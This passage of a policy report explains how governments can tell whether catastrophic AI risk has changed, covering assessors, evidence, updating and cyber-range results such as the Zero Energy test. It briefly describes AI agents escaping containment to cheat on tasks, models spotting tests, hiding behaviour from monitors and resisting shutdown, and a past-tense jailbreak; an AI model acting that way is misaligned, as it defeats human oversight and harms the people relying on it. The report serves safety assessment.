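# How governments can judge whether the risk from advanced AI has changed, and when policy should change with it

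## Catastrophic AI risk and the governments that assess it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, very many deaths or the breakdown of essential systems across a country or more. Existential risk is the most extreme form, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No AI-caused catastrophe has occurred, so governments cannot estimate how likely one is by counting past cases, as they can with floods or road deaths. They have to reason from tests, smaller accidents and attacks, and expert judgement. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to assess the risk in this way.

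Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time, including those a company has built but not released. The unreleased systems matter because, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. Because the frontier moves, any statement about what frontier AI can do needs a date. Many of the newer systems work as agents, which means that they take a goal, then plan, use software tools and act with little supervision.

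Safeguards are measures that developers or users take to stop a capable system from causing harm. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, limit what an agent can access, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. No single safeguard is dependable, so developers use several together. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to safeguard because users can remove the protections and the developer cannot recall the model. Assessors have to consider capability and safeguards together, because a strong model with good safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one with none.

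### Three routes to catastrophe

AI could help people who want to cause mass harm with biological or chemical weapons but lack the skill. Making a pathogen or toxin takes several stages of work, and a failed experiment at any stage can stop a novice. A general-purpose AI system can explain the published science, adapt a laboratory procedure and help to diagnose what went wrong. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That study tested knowledge, but an attacker would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do the work by hand. Researchers measure the practical effect of AI through uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Weapons treaties and security laws restrict such experiments, so the tasks are often harmless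 substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices to build weapons.

A cyberattack becomes a catastrophe if it disables something a country cannot do without for long, such as its power grid or payment systems. Attackers choose a target, find a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, and keep their access long enough to steal or destroy. AI can speed up each stage, and a fully automated attack could run against far more targets at once. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws planted in real software. Bengio and colleagues also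 cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Defenders can use the same capability to find and patch flaws first, so its effect on risk depends heavily on who gets it and who uses it sooner.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues focus on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible, and set out three conditions for them. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as carrying out long plans, hiding its behaviour from monitors and resisting shutdown. It must also tend to use them against people's intentions, and this tendency can arise by accident in training. For example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always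 sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Finally, people must have deployed the system where it can do damage, for instance with access to cloud computing or authority to move money. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, or that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, while others consider human extinction plausible.

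Two judgements in the February 2026 edition now look out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, and that nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. Their evidence stopped before December 2025. By September 2026 Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, was describing AI agents that had "escaped their individual containment to cheat on assigned tasks" and had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. The speech was a call to action rather than a scientific review, and an agent that escapes a test and is then stopped falls well short of the severe cases. Even so, a minister who relied on the February edition that autumn would have been using an assessment that its chair no longer held.

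### Who does the assessing

Five bodies matter most, and they differ in what they can see and in what they can make a company do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, and it tests leading models before and after public release. Its researchers examine how far a model can assist a cyberattack, how well safeguards hold up against misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. They report their findings to policymakers in the UK and allied governments. AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so its access before release depends on the companies' cooperation.

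The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 continue under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. A test of the public version might not reveal this. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

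Access of that kind is valuable to the government but less useful to anyone trying to check its conclusions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August. Some of the measuring tools are public. In October, Scale AI published DualChem through a partnership with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI. DualChem is a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry.

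The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the five assessors backed by law. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, require their developers to hand over documents, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Act is accompanied by a voluntary code of practice, and Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have signed it. Signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the Office, which should give it evidence that a body limited to testing models would miss. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, while Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.

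METR is a non-profit research organisation in California that evaluates frontier AI independently of any government. Its researchers produced one of the field's most familiar measures, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. The February 2026 edition uses that work to estimate that this length had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. METR cannot compel companies to cooperate, so each company decides whether to let METR's staff in and how much to show them. This affects how independent any such assessor can be.

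The *International AI Safety Report* reviews existing research and runs no tests of its own. World leaders gave it its mandate at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and an independent writing team decides the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on the drafts. AISI provides part of the secretariat. This broad involvement makes the report useful as common ground between governments that disagree about policy, but the report is slow because it has to wait for the studies it draws on.

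The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. The series has sometimes published more than once a year. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covered technical safeguards and risk management, came out between the first and second editions. No such update to the February 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. The closest thing to a newer international assessment is the *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released in July 2026. The panel is a separate United Nations body of 40 scientists and experts, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. Its next annual report is to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

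### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say their work is meant to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Rules written too early can become outdated. Some existing rules use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide how much risk management its developer must do. That was a reasonable proxy while capability came mainly from larger training runs. Developers have since found that they can also raise capability by giving a trained model more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month,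 whereas major legislation usually takes years, so an outdated rule may stay in force for some time. But waiting to regulate can permanently remove options. If a company publishes an open-weight model and researchers later discover that it has a dangerous capability, regulators cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Evidence about AI risk arrives slowly for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is scientific. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Better research may shorten this delay. The second is that developers know what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, but often do not share this information for commercial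 reasons. More laboratory work by outsiders will not supply it. It will become available only if companies disclose more or governments gain the power to inspect them.

The dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues state it, favours neither early action nor waiting, though people sometimes treat it as an argument for early action. It names two errors but gives no rule for trading one against the other. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leans further towards haste. It says that policymakers need evidence to govern well but that the chance to act may pass before the evidence becomes clear, and it omits the drawbacks of a bad early measure. How much weight each error deserves depends on the harm being considered and on whether a government could later undo the measure.

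Few governments in late 2026 are deciding how to respond to AI risk for the first time. Most already have a law, a testing agreement or a policy of leaving matters to companies, and each of those choices rested on some view, perhaps never written down, of how large the risk was. The useful question is therefore what would justify a government in concluding that the risk has changed since its last decision.

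An alarming statement can be true without showing that the risk has changed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying, at the launch of the panel's findings, that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. Science could not have guaranteed this in 2023 either, so the lack of a guarantee does not show that the risk has risen since then. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could reflect help from AI or simply better detection. When a new model passes a dangerous-capability test that its predecessor failed, the overall risk may not have risen, because the developer may have strengthened the safeguards in the same release. Reassuring evidence needs the same scrutiny, since a year without a serious incident may mean that defences improved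 or that nobody with the means to do great harm happened to try.

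## What it means for the level of risk to change

When people say that the risk from AI has risen, they may mean that the world has become more dangerous, that they have learned something about an existing danger, or that more people are now worried about it. These changes often occur and are reported together, but governments need to distinguish them because each calls for a different response, and an increase in worry alone calls for very little.

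Suppose a company releases a model, and a year later researchers build a better test and find that the model can break into a type of network that nobody thought it could. The estimate of the risk rises after the test, but the danger rose when the model was released, because anyone who knew how to draw out the ability could have used it from then on. Officials who date the danger from the test will get the trend wrong and may look for a recent cause, such as a new group of attackers, when there is none. They would do better to search the past year's records for attacks they misread and to ask what else the old test missed.

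Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, staff raised the cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. One recent frontier model had been reliable on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With the higher cap it was equally reliable on tasks of about 4 hours, although nobody had altered the model. Attackers could have afforded the extra tokens too, since AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. In the terms used by *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a test records only a model's performance, meaning the capability it shows, and not its competence, meaning the capability it has.

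But part of AISI's finding reflected a real change in the world. When its staff gave older models the larger budget too, those models gained less from it than newer ones did. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. The old cap had therefore hidden some real progress as well as some ability that older models already had. This suggests that assessors can tell the two apart by running the new test on the old model. If only the new model does well, the world has changed, but if the old model also does well, assessors have learned that the ability already existed.

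Estimates can change even when no model has changed and nobody has discovered a new ability. METR (2026) estimates how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling. When it switched to a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the figures for older models fell. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A comparison between figures from before and after either revision would include the effect of the revision as well as the progress in AI.

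Governments already make this distinction for other risks. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the impact score for a loss of drinking water rises to 5, the highest score, because further analysis indicated much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected, not because the water supply had become more fragile. The government attributes other revisions in the same edition to changes in the risks themselves or to its own work on resilience. Assessors of AI risk could give a reason of this kind for every revision they publish, with almost no extra work.

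Attention is harder to handle because it often follows real evidence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's chart of task lengths helped set off calls for a slowdown before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. The chart rests on data, but how much notice a finding gets also depends on other things, such as how striking it is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that studies that find nothing attract less notice, so the influential studies they reviewed probably lean towards alarming results. Attention can also alter the data. Part of the rise in reported AI misuse that Bengio and colleagues record over the year to February 2026 presumably happened because more developers had begun publishing regularly on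 cyber threats.

### Harm, period and assumed policy

A risk level is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period, given stated policies. Published estimates differ in all three. If two estimates differ in any of them, the gap between the estimates does not show that the risk has changed or that the estimators disagree.

Definitions of the harm vary enormously. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster-reduction office, counts an event as a global catastrophe if it could kill at least 10% of the world's population, and mentions a rival threshold of 25%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The first version of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Measurement challenges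 in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, according to the UN briefing. An AI-caused event of that size would exceed the million-death threshold several times over but reach only about a hundredth of the 10% threshold.

The time periods vary almost as much. The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years and accidents and natural hazards over five, reasoning that malicious threats change faster. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed risks over the next 30 years under a 2022 US law. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the next five years, and the experts gave many AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study also cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put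 the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The two results are compatible, because the tournament figure is for extinction over most of a century and the survey figures are for a much smaller harm over five years.

Estimates that differ only in the period they cover can sometimes be converted to a common period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of policies to slow AI development, uses a monthly hazard rate, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened already. The monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A rate of 1% a month gives *H* = 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11%. Similarly, a 5% chance over two years corresponds to about 12% over five, but this second conversion assumes that the hazard rate stays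 constant, and with AI that assumption is usually in dispute.

When people state a level of risk, they most often leave out the policy they are assuming. Saeri and colleagues put the same questions to their panel of 272 experts under two scenarios. If organisations and governments continued existing practices, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. Whether or not these numbers are reliable, the panel, the harm and the period were identical, so the difference came from the assumed policy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a scenario where the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Those figures are inputs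 to a model, not estimates of the real risk.

If a government adopts a strict policy and its assessors later publish a lower estimate of the risk, the policy may account for the entire fall. In that case, the risk would rise again if the government dropped the policy. A minister considering whether to relax the rules therefore needs an estimate of the risk under the relaxed rules, not the published estimate of the risk under the strict ones.

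### The components of risk

In the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition of its risk register, assessors judge the likelihood of a malicious attack by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. With AI, it helps to add access as a fourth factor, because much of the capability is in a model that the would-be attacker may or may not be able to use. A recital of the EU AI Act, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, similarly links risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

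For loss of control, the model's own tendency to harm takes the place of intent. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires developers to examine a model's propensities and affordances, roughly what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do. Risk therefore has four components: capability, access, intent or tendency to harm, and weakness of defences.

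An invented example shows how access, capability and defences combine to set the level of risk. Suppose that each year 200 people want to bring down a power grid and have access to a suitable model, that the model gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a working attack, and that one working attack in ten gets past the defences. The yearly risk is then about 2% (200 × 0.001 × 0.1). A new model doubles the chance of producing a working attack to 2 in 1,000, but defenders get it first and use it to repair so many flaws that only one working attack in 40 succeeds. The yearly risk falls to about 1%, even though the new model is more capable. Later someone publishes a copy of the model without its safeguards, and the number of would-be attackers with access rises from 200 to 1,000. This raises the yearly risk to about 5% without any model becoming more capable.

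Multiplying the components is a simplification because they affect one another. A more capable model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried to cause harm. In a loss-of-control case, one improvement can raise two components, because a system that becomes better at hiding its behaviour also weakens the monitoring meant to catch it. Capability is not a single quantity either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities can support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow, and that a narrow ability can matter a great deal if the system has a powerful interface. An assessor who looks only at one score for one model could miss both effects.

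### Acuteness

Acuteness is how pressing a risk is, which depends on its level, how fast it is rising, and how little time remains to act. A constant yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 2% over ten years. If the risk starts at 0.2% and doubles every two years, it reaches 3.2% a year by the ninth year, and the ten-year total is about 12%, half of it from the last two years. An assessment of only the next twelve months would show 0.2% in both cases, so a government that wants to judge acuteness has to ask for an assessment that covers a longer period and includes the trend.

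How much time remains depends on the speed of government as well as the speed of AI, so faster legislation would make the same risk less acute. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% today, ministers want a law in force before it passes 1%, and a law takes four years from proposal to enforcement. (The 1% is arbitrary; the level of risk at which action is worthwhile needs its own argument.) If the risk doubles every two years, it passes 1% after six years, and ministers have two years to decide. If it doubles every year, it passes 1% after three, and a law proposed today would come a year late.

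It also matters whether risk builds up with time or with each advance. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates with each month of use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing development spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, while state hazard continues. So if the danger comes mainly from the advances, doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, even if no single advance is more dangerous than the last.

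The terms "acute" and "chronic" may confuse British readers. In the national risk register, an acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood. The government lists the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change. This classification is based on the type of response needed, so it does not mean that officials consider AI less pressing than flooding. The government also says that AI makes cyberattacks, which are an acute risk, faster and easier to launch.

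### Updating on evidence

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the risk has risen than if it has not. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk has risen to a high level since the last review. The official then sees a test result that would occur 40% of the time if the risk had risen to that level and 10% of the time if it had not, which is a ratio of 4. The official converts the 5% into odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies by 4. The new odds are 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. A second, independent result with the same ratio makes the odds 16 to 19, or about 46%.

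After one piece of moderately good evidence, the official should still think the risk has probably not risen. After two, it is close to an even bet. Reassuring evidence works the same way, so a result four times more probable if the risk has not risen lowers the 5% probability that it has to about 1.3%. How alarming an observation sounds makes no difference to the calculation. For instance, the lack of a scientific guarantee of safety is equally probable whether or not the risk has risen, so it should not change the official's view.

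Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose two newspapers report the same AI-assisted attack. After the first report, the second is about as likely to appear whether or not the risk has risen, so its ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 17%. If the second newspaper did some checking of its own, its report might add a little confidence that the attack happened. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability to about 20%, still far below 46%.

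Shared origins are often less obvious than this. The 75% figure in *Agreements Have a Clock* also appears in Gan's paper, and both took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both papers acknowledge this, but a reader who noticed only the number could easily mistake it for two findings that agree. METR's chart creates the same problem on a larger scale. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown from people including a Turing Award winner and a US senator. A minister who hears about it from a scientist, a politician and a newspaper is still hearing about results from a single set of 228 software tasks.

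### What years without a catastrophe show

The absence of any AI catastrophe so far is also evidence, but a simple rule from medicine shows how weak it is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule for surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Three years without a catastrophe are 36 months, so the upper limit is about 3/36 a month, or about one catastrophe a year. If catastrophes happened at an average rate of one a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through three years without one.

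Three years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year, and nobody in the debate believes the rate is that high. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% a year at the same confidence would take 1,500 such years. Three years without a catastrophe are only about 6% more probable if the yearly risk is 0.2% than if it is 2%. An official who initially saw a 5% chance that the higher figure was right should lower that to about 4.7%.

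Even this reads a little too much into the record, because the rule assumes that the rate stayed the same. The models of three years ago were much weaker, so the months without a catastrophe back then are weak evidence about the models in use now. However, one a year is only an upper limit, not an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule becomes more pessimistic when its results are combined. If officials worked out separate limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control catastrophes and added them together, they would get three a year, though the record of no catastrophe of any kind already supports a limit of one.

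### Whether indicators measure the risk

Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, and past years provide little evidence about it, so assessors rely on indicators, which are observable things that tend to change with the risk level. For the most extreme risks, these are mainly capability tests and expert judgements, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes. Kasirzadeh describes this practice using a term from social science, the measurement model, which connects something unobservable to data. Courts, for example, use assessment tools to infer the chance of reoffending from a criminal record. On this reading, Anthropic's early policy used test scores, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and the setting in which a model would run to infer catastrophic risk, and then sorted models into safety levels. The method works only if the levels follow the real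 risk (validity) and different assessors would assign the same level (reliability).

Kasirzadeh objected that the policy considered one model at a time, although several models that each fall below the threshold might exceed it together. Kasirzadeh also noted that the results of attempts to provoke a model depend on the testers' skill. The policy dates from 2023, but a company or government that draws conclusions about catastrophe from test scores still has to make the same inference.

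Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their finding means that equal increases on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability, and there is even less reason to treat them as equal increases in risk.

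Uuk and colleagues examined the evidence on loss of control more directly, by scoring 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. They scored each study on whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the full range of the property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, and covers models only up to mid-2025. Such verdicts can depend heavily on how strictly the graders score the studies. For situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the verdict was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring of the same studies made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly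 plausible".

The most convincing way to validate an indicator is to compare it with the outcome it is meant to predict, as meteorologists compare forecasts with the weather. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this criterion validity. There has been no AI catastrophe to compare indicators with, but assessors can check them against less severe outcomes that can be observed. If a hacking test is valid, models that score higher on it should succeed more often against real, defended networks whose owners have agreed to the attempt. Similarly, scores on a biology test should predict how much novices gain from a model in practical work. Practical trials can also mislead, because AI can raise people's scores through fluent or lengthy answers without improving their skill, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns.

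Two further checks do not require an observed outcome. Indicators built on different methods should agree, and an indicator should not change when testers change something that does not affect the risk, such as the statistical method. Counts of AI incidents also need validating. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that, in automated driving, fewer reported events do not show that a system is safer until someone has established how the reports relate to safety.

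A valid indicator of one component of risk can still be a poor indicator of overall risk. If a capability score rises with every new model, whether or not safeguards and defences improve enough to match, then the latest rise is about as likely if overall risk has risen as if it has not. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is weak evidence of a change in overall risk. A much larger rise than anyone expected would be more informative. To show how informative a test is, assessors could write down beforehand what result they would expect if overall risk had risen and what they would expect if it had not.

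For the most dangerous abilities, it may never be possible to validate tests well. Uuk and colleagues observe that responsible researchers cannot create the realistic conditions needed, since nobody should release a self-copying system onto the internet to find out whether a test predicted its behaviour. They conclude that regulators should not expect equally mature evidence for every kind of risk. That seems right, but the same limits on experiments that keep the evidence for loss of control weak also make it hard to show that the danger is absent. A government that accepts weaker evidence here should therefore say in advance what would change its mind.

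## What gains in AI capability show about risk

People who argue that AI risk has risen often begin with a test that a new model passed and older models failed. The full argument has three premises: AI systems can now do a dangerous task; somebody, or an AI system acting without instructions, is in a position to use that ability; and existing barriers, such as a developer's safeguards or a target's defences, would not stop them. If all three are true, a risk exists, but it has risen only if at least one of them was false, or less true, at the last assessment.

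A capability test gives direct evidence about only the first premise. The evidence for that premise is now very strong in hacking. In biology, it is strong for knowledge but much weaker for hands-on laboratory work.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, testers find out how long experts take to complete tasks of varying length, then run the model on each task. Models usually succeed more often on shorter tasks, so the testers can fit a curve of success rate against task length and find the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level. AISI's hacking figures use 80% rather than METR's usual 50%, a stricter standard that gives shorter horizons. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

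AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9-fold at the newer one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

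Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. The three sets of tasks differ, so the rapid growth is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But all three estimates use the same basic method and overlapping models, so they are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

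The exact rate is much less certain than the direction. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to measure the full extent of its ability.

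A model with a time horizon of several hours cannot necessarily do every job of that length. The hacking tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. An attacker has to combine many skills in an unfamiliar network and recover when something fails.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI studies this longer kind of work on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In earlier ranges, staff planted a weak route for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, because they wanted to find out whether a model could discover and use a route on its own (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which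 advises British organisations on cyber threats, helped to review its design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest cyber range at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

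Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, at 95% confidence, that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI ran all 12 attempts against the same one. One attempt on each of 12 different networks would have been more informative about the risk to a country's companies.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is the most useful part of the result. The older model failed the same test, so the gain in ability looks real, and it took only a few months. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Part of the gain may therefore be in speed and cost.

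AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The results better indicate what someone could do after stealing a model, defeating its safeguards or getting approved access to a more permissive version.

No security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion, although automated protective software was running. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model could have avoided detection, kept its access or done lasting damage. A typical run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert team a fair chance to notice the attacker and cut it off. The lack of defenders in the test matters much less when judging the risk to companies where nobody watches the network at night or on weekends.

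A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started in a position similar to an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence of whether it can break in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

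The other conditions made the test easier than reality in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so it offers fewer ways in but also less to search through. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one standard protection was off for technical reasons, which helped the models. Even so, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The models worked without human guidance, and a skilled person steering them, better supporting software or a larger budget could have improved their results.

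*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside assessment by Irregular, was more reassuring in one respect. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened one. AISI then reported that the same model had beaten a network designed to be difficult. The difference may come from the targets, the budgets or the head start, but nobody has yet run a comparison that would show which. Irregular's scores for evasion, roughly the skill of avoiding detection, were 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, which did not test evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. Progress in evasion has apparently been much slower, which is a good reason to add active defenders to the tests before drawing conclusions about real networks.

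The NCSC's reading is close to what the evidence supports. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which the NCSC published on the same day as the results, says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as cautioning that the test is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

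The centre's most practical conclusion is that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. This claim is weaker, and easier to justify, than the claim that the risk has risen by some amount. An organisation that assumed attacks like this would be slow, expensive or dependent on scarce experts has lost one reason for its old estimate, whatever the new estimate turns out to be.

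### From ability to use

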